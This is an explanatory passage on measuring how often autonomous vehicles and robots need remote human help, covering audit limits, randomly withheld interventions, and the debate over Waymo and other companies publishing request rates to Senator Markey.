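The limit also depends on reviewers being able to see the failures. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit for a clean sample of 1,000 episodes rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. The correlation described earlier matters much more. If all 1,000 episodes came from a few periods with similar lighting and clutter, and so provided only as much information as 92 independent episodes, the limit would be over 3%. Spreading the sample over several months avoids most of this problem, as long as the software stays the same.

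The audits that companies describe to Markey can't find cases where a vehicle should have asked for help and didn't, because they start from episodes in which remote staff were already involved. Tesla checks random requests for help to see whether its staff responded correctly, and May Mobility regularly reviews its database of remote interactions. These reviews can find bad advice, like the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

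### Withholding some interventions

Audits don't show how many interventions were needed. To find out, a company can choose some alarms at random, let the robot carry on and record what happens. Random choice matters because operators who picked the alarms themselves would probably withhold help only in the easy cases. The test may risk no more than a mess when the robot is an arm moving plastic cups behind a fence.

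If fleet A withheld its response to a tenth of its 506 alarms, about nine of those 51 episodes would fail, giving an estimated share of true alarms of 18%, with a 95% range of roughly 10 to 30%. Combined with an audit of episodes without alarms, this result could be used to estimate p, f and d, which can't be estimated from the intervention rate alone.

Engineers can run this test by replaying the recorded situation in a simulator or staging it on a closed track, though the result then depends on how realistic the re-creation is. On a public road, they should not let a car continue towards a pedestrian, but they can withhold any part of a response that is safe to delay. For example, a car that has already stopped safely could wait a few seconds before requesting help, to see whether the obstruction clears.

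### Should companies publish their request rates?

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its system performs. As described earlier, its cars settle most questions themselves. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey counters that all seven companies hide their vehicles' true level of autonomy by withholding the numbers. It argues that if humans help often, the cars rely heavily on them even though nobody is steering remotely.

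The two-fleet example supports Waymo's position on safety. A high request rate could come from a cautious car or a bad one, and a low rate could come from a capable car or one that fails to detect problems.

The raw request count is also a poor measure of autonomy. Suppose two fleets each send a request every five miles. In one, the cars resolve 95% of requests before anyone answers, while in the other they always wait for an answer. The second fleet depends on people 20 times as often. This is a reason to publish more detail, such as how many requests a human answered, how many made the car wait and how many changed its plan. Waymo did not give Markey a figure for how many changed the car's plan.

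The rate also matters for emergency planning. Waymo uses it to plan staffing. City officials need it too, along with how much it rises when traffic signals fail, to judge whether 70 assistants could cope with another blackout. A company could give the rate to regulators in confidence if competitors might exploit it.

If investors and politicians treated a low request rate as proof of autonomy, publishing the rates would give companies a reason to make their cars request help less often, even when a request was sensible. Fleet A halved its interventions this way and quadrupled its missed failures. A regulator that collects request rates should therefore also collect audited counts of missed failures for the same vehicles and software.
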